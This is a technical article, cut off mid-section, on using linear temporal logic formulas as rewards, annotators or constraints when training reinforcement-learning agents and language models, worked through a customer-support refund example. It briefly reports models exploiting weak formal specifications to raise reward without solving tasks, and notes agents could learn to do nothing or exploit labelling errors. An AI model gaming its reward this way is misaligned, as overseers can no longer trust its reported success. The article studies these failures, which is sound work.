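# Linear temporal logic as a training signal: replacing or supplementing human feedback in reinforcement learning and language-model alignment

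## Background: learning from human feedback, and what a temporal-logic formula says

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as that one thing never happens before another or that every request is eventually answered. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify what a program or robot must do, because a machine can check a record of behaviour against such a statement and return a definite verdict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's opinions of a language model's outputs into a training signal. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A formula could settle some of what they judge, especially whether an assistant took its steps in a permitted order. Some researchers therefore use temporal-logic formulas to replace or supplement human comparisons. Most of the theory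 behind this work comes from robotics and control, and the experiments on language models are recent and small.

### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, to collect more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, in which the state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps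 t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, which is enough for a thermostat but not for a rule about what must have happened earlier. Much of the technical work on temporal-logic rewards starts from this limitation.

Nobody can write down a reward function for a tactful reply or a good summary, and RLHF was developed for problems of this kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that later work followed. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers the labellers had written. In the second step, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons,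 so nine outputs yield 36.

The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

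Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people actually made:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred output leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order affect its training most. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward model of this type learns how much better one output is than another but has no fixed threshold for an acceptable output.

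In the third step the language model becomes the policy. It receives a prompt, writes an output and gets the reward model's score, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a copy of π from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over outputs sampled from π, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and an unconstrained policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues used this recipe to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose outputs labellers preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

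Lambert points out that this is an unusual case of reinforcement learning. The prompt is the only state, the entire output counts as one action, and the model receives a single score at the end. Rules about order have little to constrain when there is only one action. They begin to matter when the model works as an agent, calling tools and exchanging messages over many steps, because the problem is then closer to an ordinary MDP, with a sequence of states and actions.

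Two later methods shorten the pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give its loss as

L = −log σ(β · Δ), with Δ = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so Δ is zero. Δ grows as the model's probability relative to the reference rises more for the preferred output than for the rejected one.

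Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the scores and drops the pairs. The model writes G outputs for the same prompt, each output i gets a score rᵢ, and the update weights that output by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes outputs that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all G outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens easily when the score is only yes or no.

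DPO needs a preference between two outputs, and GRPO needs a numerical score for each output. Neither formula changes if the preference or score comes from a human contractor, another language model or a program that checks a rule.

### What human comparisons cost

Published prices for a human comparison differ by a factor of a hundred. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 from an earlier data-collection project by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced, and got $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for labour alone. Lambert puts the 2026 price at a dollar or more, and at over ten dollars for some prompts. The lowest figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, which reports $0.10 to $0.70 and ten seconds to five minutes of work per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did the labelling, so the price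 is a poor guide to what a vendor would charge. The team managed only 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week and needed about nine months. Buyers also face a large minimum outlay. Lambert describes a six-week vendor contract of roughly $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

Paid human feedback is noisy. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate the researchers considered high for such a complex task.

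The obvious cheap substitute for human feedback is another language model. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, a synthetic comparison cost one to two cents, including the text of the conversation. They trained three open models on human or synthetic comparisons bought with the same budget. A thousand dollars bought 769 human examples, or close to 100,000 synthetic ones on the helpfulness task, and the human data never won at the same budget. It overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness and for two of the three models. A judge model measured these win rates, which may favor systems trained on another judge model's labels, although it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

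This weakens the simplest argument for formulas, which is that they are cheap. A formula's verdict costs almost nothing, but a judge model's costs only a cent, compared with a dollar for a contractor's. A better argument is that formulas make a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while a model's labels have low noise and high bias, so its mistakes are systematic and show up in the trained model. A formula has no noise, since it always gives the same verdict on the same record of events. Its bias can be total, because a badly written formula repeats its mistake in every case the mistake affects. But anyone can read the formula and look for the mistake, which nobody can do with a judge model's weights.

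### Propositions, traces and a support agent

A temporal-logic formula applies to a trace, a simplified record of behaviour that marks each step with the propositions true at that step. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about one step, such as "a refund was issued". The labelling function is the program or model that turns raw behaviour into a trace by deciding which propositions are true at each step.

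Suppose a language model works as a customer-support agent, and three events matter: it verifies the customer's identity (v), issues a refund (r), and notifies the customer of the refund (n). At most one of these happens at each step. A conversation in which they happen in that order has the trace v r n. The traces here omit steps at which none of them happens, because those steps don't affect the two rules below.

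The labelling function for r can be a few lines of code that check for a successful call to the payments system. The labelling function for n depends on what counts as notice. If an email with a fixed template counts, code can detect that too. If a sentence somewhere in the chat also counts, someone has to train or prompt a classifier to recognise it, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. The formula is evaluated exactly, but only on the labels, so a mislabelled trace can give the wrong result.

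### The operators

LTL adds two temporal operators to ordinary propositional logic, X for "next" and U for "until". Its whole grammar fits on a line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) follow from these in the usual way. So do the other temporal operators: "eventually" is F φ = true U φ, "always" is G φ = ¬F¬φ, and "weak until" is φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

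Pnueli's original logic, from 1977, concerns infinite traces. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi introduced LTLf, a version for finite traces with the same syntax. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) describes how removing the condition that every position lie inside the trace turns the finite definitions into the infinite ones.

| Operator | Infinite trace, seen from step i | Finite trace, seen from step i |
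|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at step i + 1 | a step i + 1 exists, and φ holds there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step i or some later step | φ holds at some step from i to the last |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at step i and every later step | φ holds at every step from i to the last |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to k − 1 | the same, with k no later than the last step |
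| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from i onwards for ever | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from i to the last step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step.

These differences can lead to mistakes when writing formulas. On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the example of a delivery robot with the rule G(low → X charge), which means that whenever the battery is low, the robot charges at the next step. If the trace ends just as the battery runs low, the robot has broken the rule, even if it was about to charge. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step. Some formulas that differ on infinite traces also become equivalent on non-empty finite ones. For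 example, G F a ("infinitely often a") and F G a ("from some point on, always a") both reduce to "a holds at the last step".

Researchers disagree about whether finite or infinite traces suit reinforcement learning better. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, chooses infinite traces because a run under discounted reward is an infinite trajectory and because robots have some tasks that never end, such as patrolling. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, choose finite traces for business processes, since every order or insurance claim eventually reaches a final state. *Time to Reason* (2026), on learning with LTLf, also considers finite traces the more natural fit for planning and for analyzing process records. LTLf is the natural choice for a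 support conversation, which ends as an insurance claim does.

De Giacomo and colleagues note that LTLf is strictly less expressive than regular expressions. No LTLf formula can express, for instance, that the number of refunds is even. Few rules of conduct need that kind of counting, and extensions of the logic exist for those that do.

### Two rules and four traces

The support agent has two rules. Rule A is "no refund until the customer's identity is verified":

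¬r W v

Rule B is "every refund is eventually followed by a notice to the customer":

G(r → F n)

Rule A uses weak until because the ordinary until, ¬r U v, would require a verification in every conversation, including one in which a customer only asks about opening hours. Weak until permits conversations in which v never happens, provided that r never happens either. In rule B, the operator F includes the present step, so a refund and a notice at the same step would satisfy the rule. If each step has at most one event, the notice has to come after the refund.

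Four traces are enough to separate the rules.

| Trace | Rule A: ¬r W v | Rule B: G(r → F n) |
|---|---|---|
| v r n | holds | holds |
| v r | holds | fails |
| r v n | fails | holds |
| (empty) | holds | holds |

The trace v r n passes rule A because verification comes at the first step, so no refund could have come earlier. It passes rule B because r is true only at the second step, and n follows at the third. The trace v r passes rule A for the same reason but fails rule B, because the conversation ends after the refund without a notice. The trace r v n fails rule A because the refund comes at the first step, with no verification at or before it. Here ¬r neither holds until v arrives nor holds throughout, so both halves of the weak until are false, and the later verification does not change that. This trace passes rule B because a notice follows the refund.

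In the fourth trace, the agent does nothing. No refund occurs, so ¬r holds throughout and rule A is true. Rule B is also true, because it concerns only steps with a refund. De Giacomo and colleagues allow a trace with no steps, while *Time to Reason* excludes it. The result is the same either way, because a trace of one or more steps in which none of the three events happens also satisfies both rules. Similarly, one trace of the delivery robot in Fionda and colleagues meets the charging rule simply because the battery never runs low. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A system trained on such rules may learn to do nothing, since that scores as well as doing the job properly.

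### Safety and liveness

Rules A and B also differ in when a violation becomes certain. Rule A is a safety formula, which means that every violation is certain after some finite opening part of the trace, whatever follows. Once the agent has issued an unverified refund, nothing later in the conversation can satisfy the rule. Rule B is a liveness formula, which means that every finite opening part of a trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. After v r the agent still has to send the customer a notice, but it has not yet violated the rule because it may send one later.

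Many formulas combine safety and liveness requirements. For example, the ordinary until, ¬r U v, is equivalent to (¬r W v) ∧ F v. The first part is a safety requirement (no refund before verification), and the second is a liveness requirement (verification eventually happens).

A finished trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. For a run in progress, De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts: permanently violated, temporarily violated, temporarily satisfied and permanently satisfied. A temporary verdict can still change as the run continues. Rule A starts as temporarily satisfied, then becomes permanently satisfied if v comes first or permanently violated if r comes first. Rule B also starts as temporarily satisfied, but a refund makes it temporarily violated until the next notice. Its verdict never becomes permanent during the run, because another refund and another notice always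 remain possible.

When a run ends, the verdict at that moment becomes final, which changes how liveness rules such as B work. On an endless trace, nobody could ever catch the agent breaking rule B by watching it. On a finite trace, the verdict is known at the last step, but it can depend on where the run stops. If a step limit cuts a conversation off between the refund and the notice, the trace v r counts as a breach.

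During training, a trainer can trace a violation of rule A to the step that caused it and penalize that step. Rule B is violated when a required event never happens, so the trainer can detect the violation only when the conversation is over, perhaps many steps after the refund.

### Reward, annotator or constraint

A formula can enter training in three places. The most direct is as the reward. The verdict on a trace, 1 for satisfied and 0 for broken, replaces the reward model's score r(x, y), and an algorithm such as GRPO trains the model on it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, did the same with a different kind of formal specification, one that describes what a program must compute. A model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier's acceptance was the reward. In the first run the reward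 rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications without implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model try several times with the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The second pair of figures is the better measure of what a formal reward achieved there, and the gap between the two gains suggests that loosely written rules can inflate the reward.

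A formula can also rank pairs of traces in place of a human annotator. The ranked pairs then go to DPO or to an ordinary reward model, just as human-ranked pairs would. Developers already build preference pairs from simpler automatic checks. Lambert describes prompts with a testable condition, such as a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, where the output that meets the condition becomes the preferred one. For the support agent, v r n would rank above r v n. However, the two rules leave other pairs undecided. The traces v r and r v n break one rule each, and someone has to decide which breach is worse. The good run v r n ties with the empty run, although only the good run issues a refund.

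In the third role the formula serves as a constraint. Human preferences continue to supply the reward, and the formula limits which policies are admissible:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to P(the trace satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the rate of violations that the developer will tolerate. This division of labour suits the support agent, since people can judge whether a reply was helpful and courteous while the formula covers the order of events. A constraint can also act while the agent is running, through a monitor of the kind that De Giacomo and colleagues built for business processes. For rule A such a monitor could simply disable the refund tool until v has occurred. Rule B offers no forbidden action to disable, since no single step breaks it, and the most a monitor can do is to keep the conversation open until the notice has gone out.

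## Choosing what to specify and writing the formula

Whether a formula serves as a reward, an annotator or a constraint, somebody has to choose the requirement, write it in the logic and check that the formula means what they intended. Mistakes at this stage are common, and they affect later stages because training pushes a model to satisfy the formula as written.

### Sorting the requirements

A developer can sort requirements by how much of the agent's behaviour someone would have to see to judge compliance. A requirement may suit LTL if one conversation is enough, but not if someone has to compare two, because a formula is true or false of a single trace. The developer then lists the events that the requirement mentions, checks whether a program can detect each one, and identifies the pattern that connects them. LTL can express order (no a until b), prohibition (never a), obligation (whenever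 a happens, b eventually follows) and counts up to a fixed limit (at most two of a).

The table sorts six requirements for the support agent. The first two are rules A and B. Besides v, r and n, the table uses d for "the agent refuses a refund" and c for "the customer was told clearly why".

| Requirement | What it depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund until the agent has verified the customer's identity | order of logged events | ¬r W v |
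| 2. A notice follows every refund | obligation between logged events | G(r → F n) |
| 3. At most one refund per conversation | count of logged events | G(r → ¬X F r) |
| 4. After refusing a refund, the agent clearly explains why | obligation, with a judgement about "clearly" | G(d → F c) |
| 5. Of two correct replies, the more helpful one is better | comparison between outputs | none |
| 6. Customers with the same complaint get the same outcome, whatever their names | comparison between conversations | none |

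The third formula allows at most one refund. A limit of two requires ¬F(r ∧ X F(r ∧ X F r)), which rules out a third refund, and each increase in the limit adds another level of nesting. LTL cannot compare two unbounded counts, so no formula can require exactly as many notices as refunds.

The fifth requirement is the kind of judgement for which developers collect human comparisons. A formula divides all possible conversations into two groups and treats everything within a group as equal. Using k formulas can make up to 2ᵏ groups, but the formulas don't rank them. A reward model's scores can represent both slight and strong preferences. A developer could ask a judge model to mark each reply as helpful (h) or not and then write the valid formula G h. But the judge model would still have to decide what is helpful, and the logic would add only the requirement that every reply pass. A formula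 for tone would have the same limitation.

The sixth requirement is a hyperproperty, a property of several runs taken together. We can't tell from a trace in which a customer gets half the money back whether a customer with another name would have got all of it. Ordinary LTL, and any reward computed from it one conversation at a time, therefore cannot detect such a difference in treatment. Testers can check for it by running the agent twice on the same complaint with only the name changed, and logicians have extended LTL so that a formula can refer to more than one trace.

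People also sometimes decide that LTL can't express a requirement when it can. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students, asking them to translate English sentences into LTL. In the first round, four answers were that the sentence had no LTL equivalent, and all four were wrong.

### The labelling function

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use a labelling function hand-designed from the environment's simulator. That works well for a simulated robot, because the simulator already stores the robot's position.

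The support agent's label r, which code reads from the payments system, can be almost as exact. Somebody still has to decide whether store credit counts as a refund, but after that, two programmers should produce the same labels.

The label c, by contrast, requires judgement. If the agent writes, "Your purchase falls outside our 30-day window," one reviewer may find that clear, while another may want the agent to give the purchase date. Whether the developer uses human reviewers, a trained classifier or a prompted judge model, the labelling function still depends on the judgement that the formula was supposed to replace. That judgement is narrower, though, because a reviewer only has to decide whether one message gave the reason clearly, not which of two long conversations is better.

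Errors in such labels can add up quickly. For example, the rule "never reveal another customer's details" can be written G ¬k, where k means that a message reveals such details. If a classifier wrongly reports k on 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of being wrongly marked as breaking the rule. Errors in the agent's favour are worse during training, because the agent can learn to produce them.

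Li and colleagues avoided hand-designed labels by training a classifier on recorded behaviour already labelled for each proposition. The agent then used the classifier's labels to compute its own reward for new tasks built from the same propositions. This worked in an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, where methods for learning the meaning of whole instructions failed. A developer can use one set of labels for many formulas, whereas a comparison between two conversations records only which one somebody preferred.

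### Writing the formula by hand

Even with perfect labels, people often write the wrong formula. Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys over about two years, mostly with students on an applied logic course and once with 29 researchers who had used LTL. Participants translated short English sentences into LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

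Writing formulas was the hardest task. In the two later student rounds, 47% of the formulas were wrong, compared with 28% of the researchers' formulas. Translating formulas into English was easier, with errors in 23% and 24% of the students' translations and 15% of the researchers'. Some of the writing errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point or that it switches from off to on. The students were also told to check only the syntax of their formulas, so they lacked help that a professional would have.

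The most common error in writing formulas was omitting "always" (G). For the support agent's second rule, this would produce r → F n instead of G(r → F n). Without the G, the formula requires a notice only if the refund comes at the first step. The trace v r satisfies it because the conversation opens with a verification, even though the customer is never notified of the refund. An agent trained on this formula could skip every notice as long as it never began a conversation with a refund.

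Many participants also confused "until" with "weak until", the operator that rule A needs. Others thought that "until" requires its left side to become false when its right side becomes true. Greenman and colleagues began the project after hearing a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the surveys to LTLf and again found mistakes among experts.

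### Letting a language model translate

A developer can also write the rule in English and ask a language model to translate it into a formula. A parser can check whether the formula is syntactically correct. The formula is semantically correct if it is true of exactly the traces the developer had in mind, but a program can check this only against a formula already known to be right, which a developer with a new rule doesn't have.

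Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, give examples of translations that parse but are wrong. They worked with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed. For a requirement that a signal "remains" below 0.3 for a certain interval, a fine-tuned model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". Another requirement was that a car must brake when it is in reverse and its rear radar detects an obstacle. The model left out the reverse gear, so its formula required braking whenever the radar detected something.

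*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents and found that translations had high syntactic validity but low semantic correctness. It cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct. That benchmark used PDDL, a language for describing planning problems through actions, their preconditions and their effects, so the figures don't carry over directly to LTL. The review also gave seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

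For LTL itself, published accuracy depends heavily on how much of the task the test covers. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into parts. "Lifting" finds the phrases that describe events and replaces them with placeholders. A translator then turns the simplified sentence into a formula, and "grounding" matches each placeholder to an event the system can recognise. The paper's benchmark, VLTL-Bench, combines 43 sentence patterns with events from a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. In one warehouse sentence, a system has to work out that "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" means deliver(bench, loading_dock).

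The best translator, a small model trained for the purpose, got 100% of the formulas right when the sentences already contained placeholders. Grounding was much harder. The best models matched every event in a sentence correctly for 69% of the search-and-rescue sentences, 51% of the traffic sentences and 13% of the warehouse sentences. When English and colleagues combined the best components into a complete system, accuracy was 54%, 60% and 46% respectively. These scores may overstate the system's accuracy, because they almost match the share of formulas that were true of one sample trace and false of another. That is a looser test than equivalence and may explain why the warehouse score is so far above 13%.

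The grounding tests used small OpenAI models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A support desk also has an easier grounding problem than a warehouse with 80 types of object, since its agent may have only a dozen tools with fixed names. But given these results, a developer should check what each proposition refers to as carefully as how the operators are arranged.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, which still got 48% of its translations wrong after being given twenty worked examples. A program counted a translation as wrong if it was not equivalent to the reference formula. Part of that error rate probably reflects the benchmark's conventions, since a much smaller model fine-tuned on this kind of data had an error rate of about 2%. The benchmark also has conflicting reference formulas for 114 of its instructions, so no translator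 could match them all.

Their remedy is to let the system decline when a translation looks unreliable, which it judges using two scores. For the first, one language model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. For the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how often the formulas agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since 37.5% of the translations that came out the same every time were wrong. With both scores combined, the system ranked a wrong STL translation as more suspicious than a correct one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

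To decide which translations to accept, the developer chooses a risk budget α, the highest tolerable probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong. The system tries thresholds on n examples with known answers and selects the most permissive one that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the share of all n examples that the threshold would accept wrongly. With 600 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 59 wrong formulas. At that budget, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. On LTL, where GPT-5.2's error rates ran from 50% to 65%, no threshold met the budget and the system rejected everything.

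The guarantee is also weaker for accepted formulas, because the error budget covers all inputs and not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts 34.7% of its translations, and 10% of all inputs produce wrong formulas that it accepts, then 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong. That error rate is far too high for a rule that will shape thousands of training runs. The method can reduce the number of formulas that an expert has to correct, but the accepted ones still need a review.

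### Checking a formula by reading it

Experiments on how well people review formulas by reading them are discouraging. Reading is the natural way to review a formula, and the first section gave readability as an advantage of formulas over a judge model's weights. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people, some with experience in formal methods, 30 problems each about a simple game of capture the flag. Each problem showed a starting position and a set of STL rules for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them.

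They were right 45% of the time, while guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. Participants tended to approve the rules, so they did well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, possibly because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred English text to symbols, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Thinking through everything a set of rules permits therefore seems to be harder than reading the notation.

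In a follow-up also shortened to *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people do a similar task with only two possible answers. One group simply answered, another had to build example movements first, and a third did the same but also got feedback from the software on whether their examples obeyed the rules. Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. The group that built no examples scored 62%, and the two groups that built examples scored 66% and 67%, which was not a significant difference.

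Predicting the outcome of a game from several rules with time limits is harder than reading ¬r W v, but Siu told MIT News that the rule sets in the first experiment were much shorter than those of any real system. A careful specialist may be able to read a short rule about logged events well enough, but a manager's approval of a page of formulas can't be relied on to catch the mistakes. The bias towards approval suggests giving reviewers a different task, such as finding a bad conversation that the rules allow.

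### Asking about traces

A person who can't read a formula can still say whether a particular conversation was acceptable. Several methods use such answers to choose between formulas. For example, a language model might have proposed four translations of "a notice follows every refund", and the person's answers would help choose between them.

| Candidate | v r n r | v r r n | v r |
|---|---|---|---|
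| G(r → F n) | fails | holds | fails |
| r → F n | holds | holds | holds |
| F r → F n | holds | holds | fails |
| G(r → X(¬r U n)) | fails | fails | fails |

The developer can first ask the manager of the refund desk about the trace v r n r, in which the customer gets two refunds but hears only about the first. If the manager rejects it, only the first and last candidates remain. The developer can then ask about v r r n, in which one notice follows two refunds, a case the English sentence left open. If the manager accepts this trace, the first formula is the right one, and if the manager wants a separate notice for each refund, it is the last.

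Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that works this way. It typically takes about four candidates, computes examples on which they differ, and prompts the user to accept or reject each example. They tested it on regular expressions (patterns for matching text), access-control policies and LTL, with about 50 participants in each condition. On LTL, novices using PICK matched people with training in the field. Trained people often get LTL wrong, so this is a modest standard, but it's a considerable improvement for somebody who has never seen a formula.

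The clearest evidence for PICK comes from regular expressions. In one problem, participants needed an expression for valid calendar dates, but every candidate was wrong. Of those who chose from a plain list, 26% correctly rejected every candidate, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. On another problem, the share of correct answers rose from 22% to between 60% and 72%. The gains on the other two problems were smaller and mostly not significant.

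PICK can select only from the candidates it receives. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) instead starts with every LTLf formula up to a given size, sometimes more than five million. The program removes all formulas that contradict the labelled examples and takes the smallest remaining one as its hypothesis. It then picks another remaining formula, finds a trace that satisfies only one of the two, requests a label for that trace and removes every formula that the label contradicts. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the second without requesting a label.

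The program identified all 36 target formulas in tests where it compared every competing formula. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more when an environment limited the sequences. The teacher could also give hints in plain language, for example that a delivery must follow a pickup. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

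The teacher in these tests was a program that always knew the right answer. People make mistakes, and in Roy and Huang's method one wrong label permanently removes the correct formula. Experience with PICK suggests this would happen often. In its early trials, a single negative vote eliminated a candidate, and many participants ended up with no candidates left. Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to two votes, after which this outcome was noticeably less common. A version of Roy and Huang's method for human teachers would need a similar tolerance for mistakes, and therefore more questions.

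### What a formula costs

None of these studies measured the cost of producing a formula ready for training, but a rough estimate is possible. Roy and Huang's method needs about 16 labels per formula. If each label costs as much as a human comparison, which Banerjee and colleagues put at $1.30 to $1.55, the labels cost $21 to $25 in total. The larger expense is the specialist who defines the propositions, writes the labelling code and tests the formula. If this takes two days at $1,000 a day, the same $2,000 would buy roughly 1,300 to 1,500 human comparisons, or 100,000 to 200,000 from a judge model at one to two cents each.

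On these assumptions, a formula would become cheaper than human annotators early in a project as large as that of Ouyang and colleagues, but price alone would justify choosing it over a judge model only if it were reused heavily. Reuse is easy, because the same formula can score every trace from every later version of the agent. If the company changes its refund policy, a specialist can edit the rule and score the old traces again, while old human comparisons would still reflect the old policy.

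The saving is smaller for requirements that involve judgement, because a label such as c needs a call to a judge model for each relevant message in every trace. Formulas also replace only part of what annotators do. Of the six requirements for the support agent, code can check three, a fourth needs a judge, and the last two need some kind of comparison. This may be why hand-written rules remain common even in recent work on language models, including AgentLTL, a system for training agents on temporal-logic rules.

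Each new rule must also be checked against the others, since rules that make sense separately can be impossible to satisfy together. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for drones, where a correctly translated instruction can require a flight that the drone cannot make. Its system finds the conflicting parts of the formula and has a language model choose which deadlines or distances to relax, but it never relaxes a safety rule. A support desk could face the same conflict if it promised a refund for every valid complaint and also forbade refunds to customers who cannot prove their identity, so somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

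## Turning a formula into a reward

A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a number for each run, and preferably one for each step, while a formula is only true or false of a trace. Most methods therefore turn the formula into a reward in two stages. A compiler converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time, and the developer then decides which of the automaton's transitions earn a reward. Compiling the formula is routine, but the choice of rewards determines how fast an agent learns and sometimes what it learns.

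### An automaton for rules A and B

An automaton has a start state and a table that gives the next state for each event. It accepts a trace if the last step leaves it in an accepting state. Four states are enough for rules A and B together, (¬r W v) ∧ G(r → F n):

| State | Meaning | Accepting? | after v | after r | after n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | customer unverified | yes | q1 | q3 | q0 |
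| q1 | verified, nothing owed | yes | q1 | q2 | q1 |
| q2 | notice owed | no | q2 | q2 | q1 |
| q3 | rule A violated | no | q3 | q3 | q3 |

A step with none of the three events leaves the state unchanged. The four traces from the first section run as follows:

| Trace | States visited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| v r n | q0, q1, q2, q1 | accepted |
| v r | q0, q1, q2 | rejected |
| r v n | q0, q3, q3, q3 | rejected |
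| (empty) | q0 | accepted |

The automaton accepts the two traces that satisfy both rules and rejects the two that break one. The final state also shows what went wrong. The trace v r ends in q2, where adding a notice would still make it acceptable, while r v n enters q3 at its first step and can never leave.

A compiler can build this machine from smaller ones. Rule A needs three states (unverified, verified, violated) and rule B needs two (nothing owed, notice owed), so running them side by side gives six combinations. One is impossible and can be removed, because an unverified customer can never be owed a notice without the refund having broken rule A. The two combinations in which rule A is broken can merge, since neither can lead to acceptance, which leaves four states.

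Longer formulas can need far more states. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a double-exponential worst case for LTLf. The number of states can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Automata grow because the current state is their only memory. To check the rule "the third-last step was a refund", an automaton has to record which of the latest three steps were refunds, which takes eight states, and each further step back doubles the number. Combining rules also multiplies the states, so ten rules with three states each can produce up to 59,049 combinations. Camacho and colleagues note that existing compilers nevertheless work well in practice. Rules of conduct like A and B also tend to be short.

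### The product MDP

Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent's state contains only the latest message and the account balance. The state is the same whether or not the agent verified the customer ten messages ago. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must therefore be the same for a refund in both cases, although rule A allows the refund only if the customer was verified.

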